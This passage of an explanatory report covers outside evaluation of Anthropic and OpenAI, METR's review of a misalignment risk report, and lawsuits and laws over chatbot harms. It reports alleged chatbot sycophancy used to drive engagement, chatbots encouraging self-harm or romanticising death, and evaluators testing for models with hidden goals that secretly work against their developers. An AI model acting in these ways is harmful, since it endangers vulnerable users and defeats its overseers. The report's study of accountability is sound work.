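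The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agreed on a judgement about Anthropic but probably not on what it should do. The statement also doesn't contradict SaferAI's ranking, because a company can have the best framework of the twelve and still not be safe.

In October 2026, the outside evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe caused by its models pursuing goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's training and safeguards. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect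 a higher risk. If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable, even if Anthropic keeps all its current promises.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

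Anthropic has started to carry out its pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its conclusions, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Readers will have to trust Anthropic to have METR remove only details that would help attackers, not embarrassing ones.

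Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR has too few people for the job, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR also lacks the legal powers of the government supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared the evaluators.

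METR's October review is some evidence against the first objection, because friends of the company could have written a much kinder one. It doesn't answer the last objection, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem can tell Anthropic and, within limits, the public, but can't stop a release.

Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture for this kind of evaluation, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building it up. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, or settled who should pay them. Accenture can supply far more people than METR, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want those businesses to trust the models it evaluates.

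OpenAI moved later and promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden goals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the arrangement as a first phase and as fulfilling the White House accord, but didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement plausibly satisfies the accord. It will become clear when the first phase ends whether the company is retreating or only starting slowly.

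Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the pledges may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or funding, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Access also depends on staff being willing to talk, and the disputed dismissals at OpenAI may have made them less willing.

The main limitation for ordinary users is the scope of the evaluations. Apollo's principles concern AI systems that secretly work against their developers, and evaluators under the September pledge are meant to check whether a company keeps its existing safety commitments. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the A/B test results for a new chatbot personality and see whether anyone had measured emotional dependence. But if the company never promised to measure it, the evaluator would have no broken commitment to report.

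## Court cases and regulation: making companies bear the cost of harm

A court can hold a company responsible for harms it never promised to measure, including everyday harms that safety frameworks leave out. Lawsuits also raise the share of the harm that a company pays for. By December 2026, dozens of families and at least ten American states had sued chatbot companies, and most of these cases were still at an early stage.

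### What a claimant has to prove

Product liability is the strictest form of liability for a company. The claimant must show that a defect in the product caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, rely on the first test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A company may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

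In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused the injury. American judges sometimes use a formula to decide what counts as careless. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. If a filter would cost $5 million a year and prevent a one-in-ten chance of a $200 million loss, the company should have installed it, because $5 million is less than $20 million.

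Consumer protection law covers misleading statements and unfair practices. A state suing under it usually has to show that a claim was likely to mislead people, but doesn't have to prove that the claim injured anyone in particular. Federal children's privacy law requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. The government must show that the service was aimed at children or that the company knew the user was a child. Parents can't sue under that law, so they have to sue under other laws.

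Causation is often the hardest thing to prove in product liability and negligence cases. Civil courts ask whether the company more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose an update raises the number of users in crisis by a tenth, from 70 to 77 in every 100,000. The update caused seven of the 77 crises, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 9%. None of the 77 people could win on statistics alone. Claimants therefore rely heavily on transcripts, which show what the chatbot told a particular person but not what that person would have done without it.

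### Product, speech or platform?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not subject to product liability law, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In a May 2025 ruling in a case against the companion app Character.AI, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in it, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is plainly a design matter. A flattering answer looks like expression, but it also results from a design decision, because the company produces flattery by setting the weights on its reward signals.

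Losing this argument wouldn't necessarily end the families' cases. In 2023, a California court decided that social media platforms weren't products but let young users' negligence claims go ahead.

Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. Conway let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls her refusal a mistake. The law professor Goldman stresses in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that her wording left the question open. The defence has some force, because a company that had to pay for every harmful sentence might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide in history or philosophy. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told the Daily Journal that machines shouldn't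 get legal protections that people lack.

Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post, has mattered less than many people expected. A chatbot's replies are generated by the company's own product. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026) is more cautious, and reports that most of the early cases rest on claims that don't involve Section 230. According to *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026), courts have become more reluctant to apply the law when a company asks them to dismiss a case, but the company can still raise it later.

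Ordinary care can be a defence too. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on OpenAI's warnings to users and its extensive work to reduce such errors. This defence rewards companies for making their products safer, although a warning costs much less than a better model. It won't always end a case early. In July 2026, Google failed to get a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

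### The cases against Character.AI

Conway's ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of romantic conversations with a Character.AI character. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) criticised the app's memory for capturing psychiatric profiles of children. Conway let most of the claims proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices. She also allowed product liability claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, according to Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

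No court will now make that finding, because the parties settled in January 2026. The companies also settled with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They agreed to new safety features for users under 18, but didn't disclose most of the terms or say whether they had paid anything. The families avoided years of litigation, but other companies and their insurers can't tell from the settlements how much this kind of harm costs.

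Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month. Newly unredacted passages of the complaint allege that in 2025 the app's chatbots told a user worried about their weight to starve for a week or two, and encouraged another who was thinking about self-harm. The complaint describes some of the users as children but doesn't give their ages. The company has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools. Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* and couldn't, which is mildly encouraging, but this was only one journalist's quick test.

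### The families' cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, it helps them show that a safer design was available and cheap.

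In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury could see those messages as a safeguard at work, or as proof that the system had repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). Staff have described such warnings, but about a later version of the model, the April 2025 update.

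In February 2026, the San Francisco court brought twelve cases together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases JCCP 5431 Order Re* (2026), shows that OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. Coordination saves everyone from arguing the same point dozens of times, but it can delay a family whose case is further along. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July lawyers told Judge Ethan Schulman to expect 50 or more cases, in litigation that could last years. By December he had 33, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question.

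Other suits concern violence against third parties. A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while the California cases proceed. He reasoned that a duty to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that it may have known different things about self-harm than about harm to others (Daily Journal). The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

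The first half of that reply would be harder to make in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the police (Michigan Public (2026)). If that is true, the argument will be about what the company should have done after flagging the account.

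### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. All except the count of fraudulent misrepresentation also name Altman. Florida wants punitive damages on some counts and an order barring OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already opened a criminal investigation over the university shooting. He has said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person, but that doesn't help Florida's lawyers prove that OpenAI's conduct broke the law, as they must still do.

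Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly allege that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the alleged façade of safety included the company's non-profit origins, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy to increase engagement and dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

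These claims avoid the problem of the 77 crises, because the states can argue about what OpenAI said instead of proving what caused one person's breakdown. OpenAI could point to the risks it has disclosed, as it did successfully in Georgia. But a parent who reads that a chatbot may get facts wrong doesn't learn from that warning that it may encourage a child's delusions. Florida and the eight other states are suing in nine courts, which could reach different conclusions about the same product.

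### Rules made for chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. As signed, it covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, but not ones that only do customer service. Operators must have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user that the chatbot is a machine, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

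An earlier draft of the law would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more. Legislators removed that part, so the law deals with crises much better than with the engagement that may lead to them. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's count of its referrals to the police.

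In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. It used its power to study an industry, which lets it require answers without alleging wrongdoing, but it can't impose a fine through the inquiry itself.

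Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their sale, and fine the makers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses such as their age, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. To apply this ban to an ordinary flattering chatbot, a regulator would have to show that it causes significant harm in one of these ways.

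The White House has proposed a single national standard to replace state AI laws, and wants states not to hold developers liable when others use their models unlawfully, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. The proposal, if Congress adopted it, would probably weaken the shooting cases more than the suicide cases.

### Do lawsuits change products?

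Chatbot companies have added several protections since the first suits:

| Change | Date | Pressure beforehand | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gets parental controls | 29 September 2025 | Raine suit, 34 days earlier; federal inquiry, 18 days earlier | OpenAI had promised them on the day the Raines sued |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | 25 November 2025 | Garcia's suit in 2024; more suits and the federal inquiry in September; California's law in October | Any of these, or bad publicity, could explain it |
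| ChatGPT lets adults name a trusted contact | 7 May 2026 | Suits for six adults in November; Tumbler Ridge suits in April | OpenAI had raised the idea in August 2025 |

The order of events fits the theory that lawsuits make companies act, but it doesn't prove that a lawsuit caused what followed. It does rule out Kentucky's suit as the cause of Character.AI's limits on minors, because the company introduced them first. OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines filed their complaint, so it had either been working on them already or knew that the case was coming. Adam's death and the press coverage could have led to both the lawsuit and the new controls.

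Safety features are also likely to follow lawsuits by coincidence, because companies change their products so often. If a company announces safety features at random times, about once a month on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one will appear in the month after any given lawsuit. With 33 suits against OpenAI, almost every new safeguard will come soon after one of them.

A few changes have a clearer cause. Character.AI and Google committed to new features as part of a settlement. OpenAI accepted conditions on its safety decisions so that two attorneys general would not oppose its restructuring. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man accused of stalking his former girlfriend and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But that order affected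 only one user and did not change the product.

Better evidence may come from the lawsuits, because each side has to give relevant documents to the other. A launch memo that cited the Raine case as a reason for parental controls would be much more convincing than the launch date alone. Researchers could also compare states with and without a chatbot law, but only if companies changed their products in some states and not others.

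Even if lawsuits produce safeguards, these may not reduce harm. Parental controls, for example, do little for a family that sees no reason to turn them on. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after ChatGPT got parental controls. His family alleges that the chatbot drew him into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised death. His father told reporters that the family had never worried about it.

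### What liability can make worse

A company's internal records can be used against it in court. The lawsuits of November 2025 rely on alleged internal warnings, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel advises companies that the records they keep today may affect their liability later. A company could respond by keeping better records, or by telling staff to raise concerns only by phone. The negligence formula makes the second option tempting, because an employee who estimates the probability (P) and size (L) of a harm before a release creates evidence that a claimant could use. The decision records that reformers want would therefore be risky for a company to keep voluntarily. A law that required every company to keep them would remove much of the advantage of staying ignorant. Courts could also give companies credit for honest testing, as the Georgia court did.

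Fear of lawsuits gives a company another reason to refuse or restrict too much. Character.AI's limits protect some teenagers but take away a product that others used harmlessly.

A duty to report dangerous users would also harm innocent people. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack, and a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others. The police would receive about 12,090 names, more than 99% of them belonging to innocent people. Human reviewers could remove many of the false reports, but they would also make some mistakes. This objection is weaker against the Tumbler Ridge families' argument if, as they allege, OpenAI had already identified the account as dangerous.

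The opposite worry is that companies will pay the penalties rather than change their behavior. Stan puts recent verdicts against social media companies at $375 million, which is about three and a half days of OpenAI's revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be larger, at roughly $1.2 billion on revenue of $40 billion. But if managers thought the hypothetical $60 million update had only a 2% chance of drawing such a fine, they would count it as a $24 million expense and release the update anyway.

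Private lawsuits have the same weakness. If one victim in five connects the harm to the chatbot and sues, and half of those recover their full losses, the company pays $15 million of the $150 million in harm and still gains $45 million. Courts would have to award each successful plaintiff ten times their actual losses to make the company pay for all the harm. Punitive damages can make up some of the difference. An order to change the product can do more, because the company can't pay to leave the product as it is, but the order has to come before the company replaces the product. The California cases may last for years, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as its default model less than three weeks before the Raines sued.
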